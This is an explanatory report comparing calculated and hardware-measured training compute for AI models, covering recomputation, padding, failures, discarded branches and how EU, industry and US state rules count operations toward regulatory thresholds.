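Nvidia makes the chips, counters and training software used in all of these tests, and it employs all the authors. Working there gave them data that outsiders don't have, but Nvidia also has a commercial interest in its counters looking reliable. Outsiders could repeat most of the matrix tests on rented chips, though the NVFP4 tests used an internal benchmark. They couldn't repeat the comparisons on Nvidia's own training jobs. No group outside Nvidia appears to have published a replication of OFU, but several have compared calculated operation counts with other hardware readings.

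Prashanthi and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Science wrote a tool that calculates FLOP from a model's layers and checked it against Nsight Compute on an RTX 3090, a desktop GPU. They tested five models that process images or text.

| Model | Nsight Compute (billion FLOP) | Calculated (billion FLOP) | Calculated relative to Nsight Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 579.9 | 526.6 | 9.2% lower |
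| MobileNetV3 | 46.4 | 29.3 | 36.9% lower |
| YOLOv8n | 545.1 | 565.8 | 3.8% higher |
| LSTM | 0.80 | 0.75 | 6.3% lower |
| BERT Large | 5,835 | 5,065 | 13.2% lower |

Padding explains the large error for MobileNet, a small image model for phones. In 10 of its 15 main blocks, the number of channels is small and not a multiple of 64, but the software used tiles of 64 or 128. The chip therefore did 58% more arithmetic than the formula required. Changing the number of channels in one such layer to fit the tiles reduced its error to below 6%.

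The 13% error for BERT Large is more surprising, because BERT is a transformer whose work is mostly large matrix multiplications. Prashanthi and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to implementation overheads but don't break them down for BERT. The error could also arise because they count every tensor instruction as 2,048 FLOP. For YOLO, the chip apparently did less arithmetic than the formula predicted, possibly because the software used a convolution method with fewer multiplications or because the formula overcounted some operations.

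The study is independent of Nvidia's staff, although it uses Nvidia's tool. It gives both the calculated and the measured operation count for each model, so it tests individual models more directly than a correlation across many jobs does. But all five comparisons cover inference, which needs only a forward pass. For training, the researchers multiplied the forward-pass count by three without checking the result against Nsight Compute, and they caution that this factor may not hold for transformers.

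*Democratizing AI* (2025), a paper on training language models on supercomputers, comes closer to the comparison a regulator would want. It reports that the total calculated with the formula from *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* matched the total measured with Nsight Compute. The paper describes the check only as "a small experiment", so it is hard to know how much weight to give the result. The formula includes recomputation, so a match would support using it to estimate what the chip executes. A formula that counts only the model's own arithmetic should give a lower total.

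*Applying the Roofline model for Deep Learning performance optimizations* (2020) reports tests on Intel CPUs, whose counters record floating-point instructions by type. The researchers ran each program once in full and once with only its setup, then subtracted the second reading from the first. To check whether the counters missed half of each fused multiply-add, they wrote assembly programs whose operations they could count by hand, and the readings matched. This shows that a hardware counter can be exact, but Intel's instruction counters are more like Nsight Compute than the busy-cycle readings behind OFU.

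Enskat and Wiesner compared calculated MFU with GPU power draw in almost 3,000 training runs on six Nvidia and AMD chips. A straight line relating power to MFU explained between 37% and 84% of the variation in power, depending on the chip. Fitting a separate line for each number format and batch size raised this to 98% on the AMD chip, but each of those lines was fitted to only six configurations, which makes a close match less surprising.

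Power is a useful signal because it doesn't come from an operation counter. But the researchers had to calibrate the relationship between power and operations separately for each chip, so a formula whose results were always 30% too low would have fitted just as well. The relationship also did not hold at a batch size of one, where MFU was below 1.3% on every chip but power was at least 49% of its level at a batch size of 128. An auditor who inferred operations from power would greatly overstate the compute for such a run.

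### Formulas against chip-hours

The loosest comparison uses no operation counters. Epoch AI estimated training compute for "a few models" with both a design formula and chip-hours × peak rate × utilisation. The estimates differed by at most a factor of 1.7, which Epoch AI elsewhere rounds to "within a factor of 2". This is close enough for many purposes, since training compute varies by many orders of magnitude between models.

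A guessed utilisation could account for the whole 1.7-fold gap, since Epoch AI's typical range for large runs, 30–50%, spans the same factor. The advertised peak adds to the uncertainty because chips differ in how much of it they can reach. In *Democratizing AI*, the fastest simple matrix multiplication reached 90% of the advertised peak on an Nvidia A100 but only 65% on the AMD chip in the Frontier supercomputer. A utilisation of 60% would therefore be close to the most the AMD chip could sustain.

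Erben and colleagues also report that the two methods give similar results for models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed the necessary details. They cite earlier work by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues as showing that the results differ by at most a factor of two. Sevilla also co-wrote the Erben study, so the two sources aren't independent. The comparison may also be partly circular, because some of the disclosed utilisation figures may have been calculated with a FLOP formula.

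Epoch AI tried to measure training operations directly, but the profilers it tested, including Nvidia's Nsight, did not meet its needs. They worked when counting only the forward pass, but most gave wrong results when Epoch added the backward pass. This problem helps explain why so many published checks cover only the forward pass, although PyTorch's counter and Nvidia's tools have changed since then.

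Erben and colleagues accept that neither method gives the exact amount of compute, because driver settings, compiler optimisations and the chip's instructions can all affect it. They suggest that regulators could allow a margin of error, whose width would depend on the evidence behind the estimate. A margin of a factor of 1.7 around the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would leave estimates between 0.6 × 10^25 and 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in doubt. A margin of 12%, the largest average gap in Nvidia's jobs with at least 768 GPUs, would narrow that range to 0.9 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

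## Work that a calculation misses and a counter records

Calculated and measured totals can differ even when the formula is right and the counters work. Chips do work that a formula for the finished model doesn't describe, such as repeating part of the forward pass or spending a week training a version of the model that the developer then abandons. Leaving out this work makes the calculated total too low, but a few other causes make it too high.

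A calculated total is the number of operations per execution multiplied by the number of executions, and either factor can be wrong. If the operations per execution are wrong, for example because a formula omits recomputation, the error is one of method. Miscounting the executions, such as by leaving repeated training steps out of the count, is a record-keeping error. Complete logs can fix only record-keeping errors.

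### Recomputation

To save memory, training software may keep only some of the forward pass's intermediate results, such as the input to each layer. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the software reruns that layer's forward pass from the saved input and then calculates the gradients. Engineers call this activation checkpointing, which is unrelated to the checkpoints that developers save in case of a crash.

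If a forward pass takes one unit of work, repeating all of it raises a training step from three units to four, an increase of a third. Repeating a fraction r of the forward pass increases the step's work by r/3. In the GPT-3-sized test by Korthikanti and colleagues, the software repeated only part of the attention calculation, about 8% of the forward pass, so the work increased by 2.7%.

The increase is larger for LoRA, where a step takes only about two units, so full recomputation increases the compute by half. The increase is smaller for reinforcement learning, because generating text involves no backward pass and so no recomputation. If each token takes 2N FLOP to generate and 6N to train on, full recomputation raises the total from 8N to 10N, or by a quarter.

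"Full" recomputation may also repeat slightly less than the whole forward pass. When Pedersen and colleagues counted recomputation for their image and video model, utilisation rose from 26% to 33%. Repeating the whole forward pass would have raised it by a third, to nearly 35%, and rounding can't account for the difference. One possible reason is that the backward pass starts with the last layers, so the software can use their results before discarding them.

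Recomputation raises the measured total and leaves 6ND unchanged. Counts from a compiled graph or from PyTorch's counter include it, so two calculated totals for the same run can differ by a third. The amount of recomputation depends on the chips' memory as well as on the model. A developer with enough memory to avoid full recomputation could train the same model with a quarter fewer executed operations. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, note that developers often combine recomputation with moving data to the CPU's memory, which takes time but no extra arithmetic.

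### Recompilation

JAX compiles a separate program for each combination of input shapes and number formats. Google's tutorial calls one function on arrays of 100, 200, 100, 200 and 300 numbers. JAX compiles a program for the first, second and fifth calls and reuses an existing one for the other two. Values that the developer marks as fixed also become part of the program. Another function in the tutorial squares its input n times, so the program for n = 2 does two multiplications per number and the one for n = 3 does three.

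Compiling needs hardly any of the AI chip's arithmetic. It matters because each program has its own cost, so the total is

FLOP = cost of program 1 × executions of program 1 + cost of program 2 × executions of program 2 + …

The 32-layer transformer from the earlier example takes 6.16 × 10^13 FLOP for a forward pass on 4,096 tokens. On 2,048 tokens it takes 2.86 × 10^13, which is less than half because the FLOP for attention fall to a quarter. If the model does 900 passes on the longer sequences and 100 on the shorter ones, the total is 5.83 × 10^16 FLOP. A developer who analysed only the program for long sequences and multiplied by 1,000 would overestimate the total by 6%. Doing the same with the program for short sequences would underestimate it by 51%.

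Programs also change because engineers keep improving the code. Wan and colleagues describe a job on 1,000 GPUs that went through 28 runs in ten days. Between runs, engineers changed how they divided the model among the chips and added fused kernels. Such changes can alter padding and recomputation, so an operation count from the first day may be wrong by the tenth.

The chips may also do extra arithmetic while the software chooses its kernels. An auto-tuner runs several versions of an operation and keeps the fastest, and a hardware counter records every trial. This probably adds little to a long run. If tuning took as much arithmetic as ten training steps and the software repeated it after each of 100 restarts, it would add 0.1% to a run of a million steps. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first step after a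 restart at Meta can take several minutes, versus about 20 seconds for a normal one. But that time includes compiling and preparing data, so it is a poor measure of how much arithmetic the chips did.

### Shapes that change during training

Developers can avoid recompiling by padding every input to the same length. Google's tutorial pads sequences of 3, 8 and 2 numbers to 16 each. A mask keeps the padding from affecting the result, but the chip still processes 48 positions for 13 numbers of actual data, 3.7 times the necessary work. In a language model, padding a 6,000-token answer to 8,192 tokens adds 37% to the weight multiplications and 86% to full attention, where computation grows with the square of the length. Tile padding adds more work, though only 2–3% on average for large, well-aligned matrices in Nvidia's tests.

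6ND misses this padding if D is the number of real tokens and includes it if D is the number of sequences times the maximum length. Framework counters include it because they use the shapes of the padded tensors. Pre-training needs little such padding when developers join documents to fill each sequence, as Meta did for Llama. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning need more because answers vary in length.

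Even when software handles varying lengths without padding, the formula still undercounts attention if it uses the average sequence length. Two sequences of 2,000 and 14,000 tokens have an average length of 8,000. Full attention on two sequences of 8,000 tokens compares 128 million pairs of tokens, while the real sequences require 200 million, or 56% more. An accurate attention term therefore needs the distribution of lengths, not just the average.

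Some programs choose between calculations as they run. JAX's `where` function computes both alternatives and then keeps one, while `cond` normally runs only the one selected. If the alternatives require equal amounts of arithmetic, `where` does twice as much as `cond`. According to Google's tutorial, JAX may convert `cond` into something closer to `where` when `vmap`, a tool for processing many inputs at once, applies the function to a batch. A developer reading the source code could easily miss this conversion. When `cond` does run only one alternative, a static count can't show which one.

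Calculations can also miss padding in mixture-of-experts models, where the number of tokens each expert receives depends on the data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a flagship model that sends each token to 8 of 192 experts in most layers. For one sequence of 8,192 tokens, the average expert receives 341 tokens. If the software used tiles of 128 rows, it would pad 341 tokens to 384 and do 12.5% more arithmetic than the formula counts. With 64 sequences at once, the overhead for an average expert would fall to 0.2%. Uneven routing increases the overhead because an expert that receives ten tokens still needs a full tile.

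Other software gives every expert a fixed number of slots for tokens. The chip does as much arithmetic for an empty slot as for a full one, and a token skips any expert whose slots are full. The chip can therefore do more or less arithmetic than the formula predicts, depending on the number of slots.

Text generation repeats a loop until the model produces an end marker, so the number of repetitions isn't known in advance. Calculating the compute beforehand requires an estimate of that number, but a log of generated tokens gives it afterwards.

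### Failed steps

Developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model and everything else needed to resume training. When a chip fails, the whole job usually restarts from the last checkpoint and repeats every step completed since then. Hardware counters record the work both times, while the 6ND calculation counts each token in the training plan once.

*FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on recovering from failures faster, estimates the share of time that goes into repeated work as

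repeated share = (checkpoint interval ÷ 2) ÷ (average time between failures + average recovery time)

The formula halves the interval because a failure falls, on average, midway between two checkpoints. Wan and colleagues cite a hardware failure every 2.78 hours for Meta's training on 16,000 GPUs, and give 30 minutes as an example checkpoint interval. With a recovery time of 10 minutes, the formula gives 8%. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures reduced Llama 3's MFU by only about 1%. To keep repeated work alone below 1%, Meta would have needed checkpoints less than four minutes apart.

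ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has a system that saves checkpoints even more often, after every step, so a crash loses only about one step of work. The system slows training by less than 0.9%. In a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs, up to 97% of the time was productive. The other 3% included finding faults and restarting machines as well as repeating steps, so repeated steps must have added less than about 3%.

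*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the models of that name, gives the clearest figure for a leading model. About 4.5% of the steps the chips computed were replays or rollbacks for debugging, so the chips computed 4.7% more steps than remained part of the run. The system also replayed about 0.25% of steps because of suspected silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error. Only 6% of those replays revealed a hardware fault.

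Smaller runs can repeat a similar share of their work. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes training Solar Open on 504 Nvidia GPUs, with 20 restarts and 406 bursts of checkpoint saving in 55 days. If the checkpoints were evenly spaced and each restart lost half an interval of work, the chips repeated about 2.5% of the work. *PHOENIX* (2026), on replacing failed machines without restarting a job, simulates two failures in a run of 100,000 steps with a checkpoint every 5,000. One failure came 18 steps after a checkpoint and the other 2,366 steps after one, so ordinary restarts would repeat 2.4% of the run in total. Almost all of that came from the second failure, so when failures are few, the share of repeated work depends heavily on when they happen to occur.

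Most published reliability figures measure lost time, which is a poor guide to how much extra arithmetic the chips did. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute stall after each one, leaving 44% of the time for training. The chips mostly wait during a stall, so hardware counters record little work. A calculation that applies the MFU from steady running to all the chip-hours would therefore overstate the total by a factor of 2.25.

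Goodput is the rate of useful training progress. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) gives a goodput of 93% for Gemini 2.5, but the Gemini report gives 93.4% as the share of time that the chips spent computing. Since 4.5% of the computed steps were replays or rollbacks, only about 89% of the time went into steps that remained part of the run.

Salpekar and colleagues raised productive time from 44% to 80% by dividing the GPUs into groups, so that the others can continue when one fails. A recovering group contributes nothing to the update, so the step processes less data than planned. With one of 20 groups missing, it processes 5% fewer tokens. Multiplying the planned number of steps by the planned batch size therefore gives too high a total when groups fail.

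Skipped updates can also make a calculated estimate too low or too high. Sometimes the chips complete a step but the software discards the update, for instance because the result contains invalid numbers. An estimate that counts only the tokens in successful updates misses that work. Developers may also remove a problematic batch from the data before the chips process it, in which case an estimate based on the original data plan includes arithmetic the chips never did.

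In reinforcement learning, the model may have to generate answers again after a restart. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) proposes restarting only the part of the system that failed, so that finished answers are kept. Without such a system, a crash just after generation wastes 2N of the 8N FLOP per token in the earlier example, or a quarter of the step's compute.

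### Discarded work

After a crash, the chips repeat the same steps and arrive at much the same model. If training goes badly, the developer may instead return to an earlier checkpoint, change something and continue from there. The discarded steps used compute but contributed nothing to the final weights.

*K2-V2* (2025), a paper on an open language model, describes a severe spike in the training error near step 464,000, after which the software automatically restarted the job. The paper analyzes both the final "clean" run and the abandoned branches. But its plot of pre-training error omits the stretches that restarts erased, so anyone counting steps from it would miss the discarded work.

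Later training stages produce branches too. The smallest model in *K2-Horizon* did badly when its developers applied their reinforcement-learning recipe for mathematics to a late checkpoint, so they alternated between mathematics and coding instead. For the flagship, they trained five specialised versions and merged them. Hardware counters would register all of this work in the same way, so the failed attempt can be distinguished from the five versions that contributed to the final model only by using the developer's records.

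Rejected samples are discarded work on a smaller scale. If a model generates ten answers of equal length to each question and trains only on the best one, each training token takes 20N FLOP for generation and 6N for training, so 6ND accounts for only 23% of the total.

Failed experiments and unreleased models may take up most of a whole cluster's compute. *The Yield Rate of Large Training Clusters* (Costello, 2025), a blog post by someone at an AI company, estimates that roughly 3–10% goes into released models. Costello had to guess many of the model and cluster sizes. For Meta, he compares released models with all of the H100s he presumes the company owns, although Meta also needs GPUs to run its products. The figures are too rough to rely on, but they illustrate why a counter reading for a whole cluster would be a bad estimate of one model's training compute.

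### When the calculation is too high

Sparsity can make a formula overstate the work. If half of a model's weights are zero and the chip skips them, applying 6ND to all the weights counts twice as many operations as the chip executes. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the non-zero weights.

Frozen weights have a similar effect. Erben and colleagues calculate the total as

FLOP = (2 × trainable parameters + 4 × all parameters) × training tokens

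If each frozen weight takes four operations per token and each trainable weight takes six, a model with 100 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are trainable, needs 420 billion FLOP per token, 30% less than 6ND gives. This figure is too high if all the frozen weights come before the first trainable one, as when a fixed image encoder feeds a new language component. The backward pass then doesn't need to reach the frozen weights, so they take two operations per token instead of four.

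In a model with early exits, easy tokens skip the remaining layers. If half the tokens exit after half the layers, the model does a quarter less work than calculated by a formula that counts every layer for every token. Correcting the formula requires a record of where each token exited.

Compilers also remove operations whose results go unused or whose inputs are known in advance, and attention kernels may skip later tokens. A formula that includes this skipped work overestimates the total.

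### One run, two totals

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters, all of them active, on 15 trillion tokens. 6ND gives 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 10% below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The developer uses full recomputation, padding adds 3%, the chips repeat 2% of the steps after failures, and one abandoned branch takes 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Work | Added (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) | Type of error if omitted |
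|---|---|---|---|
| 6ND | | 9.0 × 10^24 | |
| Full recomputation | 3.0 × 10^24 | 1.20 × 10^25 | Method |
| Tile padding | 3.6 × 10^23 | 1.24 × 10^25 | Method |
| Repeated steps | 2.5 × 10^23 | 1.26 × 10^25 | Record-keeping |
| Abandoned branch | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.36 × 10^25 | Record-keeping |

The calculated total is below the threshold, while the measured total is 51% higher and well above it. Recomputation causes most of the difference and is enough by itself to push the total over the threshold, so the two totals could fall on opposite sides of it even in a run with no failures.

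The abandoned branch used about 1.2 trillion training tokens, or 8% of the plan. If the developer had enough memory to avoid recomputation, the measured total would be 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP without the branch and 1.02 × 10^25 with it, so including the branch would push the total over the threshold.

The example leaves out attention. Including it would raise both totals. Adding 4% for attention, as for Llama at 8,192 tokens, would bring the calculated total to 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

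A gap of this size isn't unusual for estimates of training compute. Erben and colleagues compared formula and chip-hour estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. But their chip-hour method uses MFU, which normally leaves out recomputation, so the causes in this example may explain little of those differences.

### What complete logs can fix

If the developer in the example kept a perfect log of every step, including the repeats and the abandoned branch, it would show that the chips processed 16.5 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. Applying 6ND to that number gives 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, still just below the threshold. A developer who knew the correct FLOP per token but had no record of repeats or branches would get 1.24 × 10^25 FLOP. In this example, correcting the FLOP per token changes the estimate more than correcting the token count, mainly because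 of recomputation.

An error in the calculation method affects every training step that runs the same program, so a short test can reveal it. The developer can use Nsight Compute to count the operations in a few steps and compare the count with the formula's result. This test would have exposed the error in Megatron-LM that tripled the calculated FLOP of a mixture-of-experts model. The job's log would have shown the same wrong figure at every step. The developer has to repeat the test whenever the code, input shapes or recomputation settings change.

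Testing a few steps can't reveal that the chips did thousands of others twice. Finding repeated steps requires a log that shows where each run stopped and which checkpoint the next one started from. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes training a model with 120 billion parameters. The first run reached step 3,009, but the checkpoint saved there was corrupt, so the next run started from step 2,909. The developers released the model from step 5,161. Using that number as the length of the training would miss 100 steps, or 1.9%, though the overlap in the logs makes them easy to find.

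When steps use different amounts of compute, a log has to include more than step numbers. It should also record the input shapes, the number of times each program ran and, for reinforcement learning, the number of tokens generated and the number used for training. Erben and colleagues' list of documents for regulators includes the training duration, chip utilisation and model architecture, but no record of restarts or repeated steps. *K2-Horizon* offers much more, with published logs from 58 training runs for its six models, including eight runs for the flagship.

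Logs help only if they cover all the work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that data centres keep a registry of what their chips do. An inspector would re-run part of the declared work, and the data centre would show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a prohibited training run. Re-running a few steps could reveal a wrong figure for the compute they used, and accounting for the chip-hours could reveal executions missing from the registry. But the inspector would need a computing facility that both sides trusted with the developer's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

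## Which operations reporting rules include

For the 100-billion-parameter run in the last example, the formula gives 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and the counters give 1.36 × 10^25, and both totals can be correct. Most of the difference comes from recomputation and an abandoned branch, which the chips executed but the finished model didn't strictly need, so better instruments wouldn't eliminate the difference. Someone has to decide whether a reportable total includes those operations.

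The most detailed official rules are the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum's brief gives the industry's preferred rules. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) criticises the brief and a draft of the guidelines for leaving out too much.

### What the Commission asks for

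The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to the cumulative compute used for training. An explanatory note in the act gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what this includes. The European Commission considers a complete list impossible because training methods change quickly. As a general rule, it says developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

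The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates counts towards this lower threshold. A model can therefore have two correct totals under the same guidelines, because the compute used to generate its synthetic data counts towards the 10^25 threshold but not the 10^23 one.

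Developers may estimate the total from chips and running time, from the model's architecture or in any other way. The true total must, in their best judgement, be within 30% of the figure they report, and they must document their method and assumptions. If a developer reports 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25. The Commission's annex on training compute doesn't cover cases where the threshold falls inside that range.

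The Commission offers 6ND as an approximation for large dense models, but its test for "large" appears to contain a mistake. The test compares the number of parameters with a twelfth of the context length in tokens, whereas Kaplan and colleagues' condition for ignoring attention compares the model's width with a twelfth of the context length. For Llama 3.1 405B on sequences of 131,072 tokens, that threshold is about 10,900. The model easily passes the Commission's test with 405 billion parameters, but its width is only 16,384, and attention adds 67% to 6ND at that sequence length.

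The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. But the Commission, which has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, will base its enforcement on them, as it explains in *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). It has promised to review the guidelines when necessary, but on 1 May 2026 its page for them still listed only the July 2025 text. The Commission's AI Office has since answered frequently asked questions about the rules. CADE's summary of those answers, *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, mentions no change to how developers should count compute.

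### Recomputation, branches and experiments

The Commission says developers "need not" include recomputation, while the Frontier Model Forum recommends that they leave it out. A developer who reports a hardware counter total that includes recomputation is therefore following the Commission's guidelines but not the Forum's.

Casper and colleagues' first principle is that developers should count all the compute they use upstream of the final system, whether or not the model needed it in theory. Their example is multiplication by zero, which chips still perform when a training method switches off part of the network. Such methods often improve the result.

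The Forum leaves out discarded branches because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. Casper and colleagues think excluding them would let developers hide substantial parts of a project.

The Commission doesn't mention abandoned training branches, but it lets developers leave out compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as research into more efficient training or failed experiments in generating synthetic data. A branch whose weights nobody reuses probably belongs in this category. A branch does count if the developer averages its weights into the final model, because the Commission includes the compute behind merged weights. In *K2-Horizon*, the five specialised versions that the developers merged would count, but the failed attempt at reinforcement learning for mathematics probably wouldn't.

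Compute from research experiments is hard to count, even for Casper and colleagues, because a company may develop a technique in one project and use it in several models. They accept that assigning the compute to one model will involve some ambiguity, and they would have the developer explain its choice in a report.

### Synthetic data and teacher models

If a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission requires it to count the compute for generating all 100. Suppose 5% of the example model's 15 trillion training tokens, or 750 billion, were synthetic, and the developer selected them from 7.5 trillion tokens generated by an earlier model of the same size. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, generating all 7.5 trillion takes 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. This would raise the total from 9.0 × 10^24 to 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold. Counting only the tokens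 the developer kept would give a total of 9.15 × 10^24 FLOP.

The rule applies only to data that isn't publicly accessible. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. The developer in the example could therefore publish its 750 billion tokens and perhaps bring its count back to 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Casper and colleagues also exempt free, open resources, but they anticipate this move and suggest that regulators could still count anything the developer itself released shortly before the model's development began, for example in the preceding six months.

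Erben and colleagues would exclude reusable synthetic data altogether, because it resembles human-written data and an auditor would struggle to determine which model produced it. They acknowledge that the AI Act's examples include synthetic data generation. The Commission took advice from the expert pool that produced their study, but followed the act on this point. The Forum's brief doesn't mention synthetic data.

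Casper and colleagues worry most about distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". They point to the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3, which leaves out the cost of training R1, a stronger model whose outputs helped train V3. They credited the Commission's draft with counting teacher models. Under the final guidelines, however, developers may leave out the compute used to train teachers and auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning.

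The guidelines are less clear about running an auxiliary model. In GRPO, passes through a fixed reference model can account for 2N of the 10N FLOP per token. The Commission exempts only the training of auxiliary models, so its general rule seems to include these passes.

### What "GPU utilisation" means

The Commission's hardware formula multiplies the number of chips, time, peak rate and utilisation. The Commission describes utilisation only as "the average percentage of GPU utilisation", without defining it. Erben and colleagues use the same formula but specify model FLOPs utilisation (MFU).

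The choice can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose the example run, without its abandoned branch, took 37 days on 10,000 H100s in BF16. At their peak rate, the chips could have done 3.16 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. Multiplying by different utilisation figures gives

- 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP with an MFU of 28.5%, counting each planned token once
- 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP with an OFU of 40%, read from counters
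- 1.58 × 10^25 FLOP with the 50% that the Commission assumes in its own worked examples
- 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP with 95%, if the developer uses the figure that monitoring tools call "GPU utilisation".

The last figure is clearly wrong because it measures only how often a chip was running anything, yet only its name matches the Commission's wording. Choosing between the first two is harder because the counter reading includes recomputation, which the same guidelines let the developer leave out. The Commission therefore accepts two methods that can give totals on opposite sides of its threshold, even if the developer makes no mistakes.

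The 30% margin doesn't resolve this. It is a share of the reported figure, so it allows larger errors in high estimates than in low ones. If the right answer is 9.0 × 10^24, a report of 1.26 × 10^25 is too high by 29% of the reported figure, which is within the margin. If the two figures are swapped, the report is too low by 40%, which is outside it.

Developers who want to avoid the extra obligations can choose the lower total, so the ambiguity is unlikely to surprise them. It is a bigger problem for the Commission, because if its staff obtained a counter total of 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP for a model that the developer hadn't reported, that alone wouldn't prove that the model had crossed the threshold.

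Defining utilisation as MFU would remove the inconsistency, but the hardware method would again depend on a FLOP formula. The Commission could instead accept counter readings and explain how to subtract recomputation. If the software repeats the whole forward pass, the developer would multiply the total by three quarters, which reduces 1.26 × 10^25 to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If it repeats only part of the forward pass, the developer would need to know how much.

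Precision causes a similar difficulty for the hardware method. Like the Forum, the Commission counts all operations equally whatever their number format, and none of Casper and colleagues' seven principles concerns precision. But the hardware method needs the right peak rate, which depends on the format. The Commission explains how to average peak rates across different chips but not across formats on the same chip, so a developer whose run mixes BF16 and FP8 has to decide how to divide the busy cycles between them.

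The undefined term also affects companies that modify other people's models. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company takes on a provider's obligations under the guidelines if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original developer reported 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP from a formula, the limit is 3.0 × 10^24. A company whose counters show 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP would appear to exceed it, but if a quarter of that was recomputation, the comparable figure is 2.7 × 10^24, which is below the limit.

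### California and New York

American legislators have specified less about which operations count. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

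New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, as well as any model distilled from a frontier model. Legislators dropped the cost condition and the distillation rule and adopted California's approach, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

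Casper and colleagues would probably regret the loss of the distillation rule, which dealt with their main concern. New York also originally required a model to exceed both a cost limit and a compute limit. They recommend that exceeding either one be enough, so that a project can't avoid the rules by being cheap but compute-intensive.

Both states' definitions now list stages of training but not kinds of arithmetic. Reinforcement learning counts, presumably including the computation used to generate text during it. The definitions leave unclear whether recomputation, padding or generating synthetic data for pre-training counts. If the example run were ten times as large, the formula would give 9.0 × 10^25 operations and the counters 1.36 × 10^26, so only the counter total would exceed the American threshold.

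Legislators presumably wrote "integer or floating-point" to include training in integer formats. Read literally, the phrase could also cover the integer arithmetic that chips do to calculate memory addresses, so anyone using counters has to decide whether to count it. No design formula includes this arithmetic.

California may still clarify its definition. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update it, and should take international standards into account, as the law firm Goodwin notes in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

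### The example run under each rule

Here is how each set of rules treats the example run, without the synthetic data:

| Work | FLOP | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6ND | 9.0 × 10^24 | Count | Count | Count | Count |
| Full recomputation | 3.0 × 10^24 | May leave out | Leave out | Count | Unclear |
| Tile padding | 3.6 × 10^23 | Unclear | Unclear | Count | Unclear |
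| Repeated steps | 2.5 × 10^23 | Unclear | Unclear | Count | Unclear |
| Abandoned branch | 1.0 × 10^24 | Probably may leave out | Leave out | Count | Unclear |
| Lowest total | | 9.0 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 | 1.36 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^24 |

The Commission and the Forum don't mention padding. It is part of the multiplications that update the parameters, but multiplying zeros doesn't improve the model. By the reasoning that excludes recomputation, the count should exclude padding too. Casper and colleagues don't name it either, but it closely resembles their example of multiplication by zero.

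When a crash forces a training run to repeat steps, one of the two attempts clearly counts. The crash erased the other attempt's updates, so that attempt resembles a very short discarded branch. But the Forum describes discarded branches as experiments, so its description may not cover steps lost to a crash.

Counting padding and repeated steps, but not recomputation or the branch, raises the total from 9.0 × 10^24 to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. This 5.1% increase is about the size of error that the Forum tolerates and far below the 30% that the Commission allows. Both totals are under the EU's threshold.

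These small items matter more if the Commission decides that the branch counts. Without recomputation, the branch adds about 0.7 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 9.7 × 10^24. Padding and repeated steps, which the guidelines don't mention, would then raise the total to 1.02 × 10^25 and put the model over the threshold.

### Tracking capability or simplifying audits

The argument for a narrow count is that it tracks capability better. If two companies train identical models and only one has to recompute intermediate results, counting executed operations could subject only that company to the EU's extra obligations, even though the models pose the same risk. A company with unreliable chips would be at a similar disadvantage.

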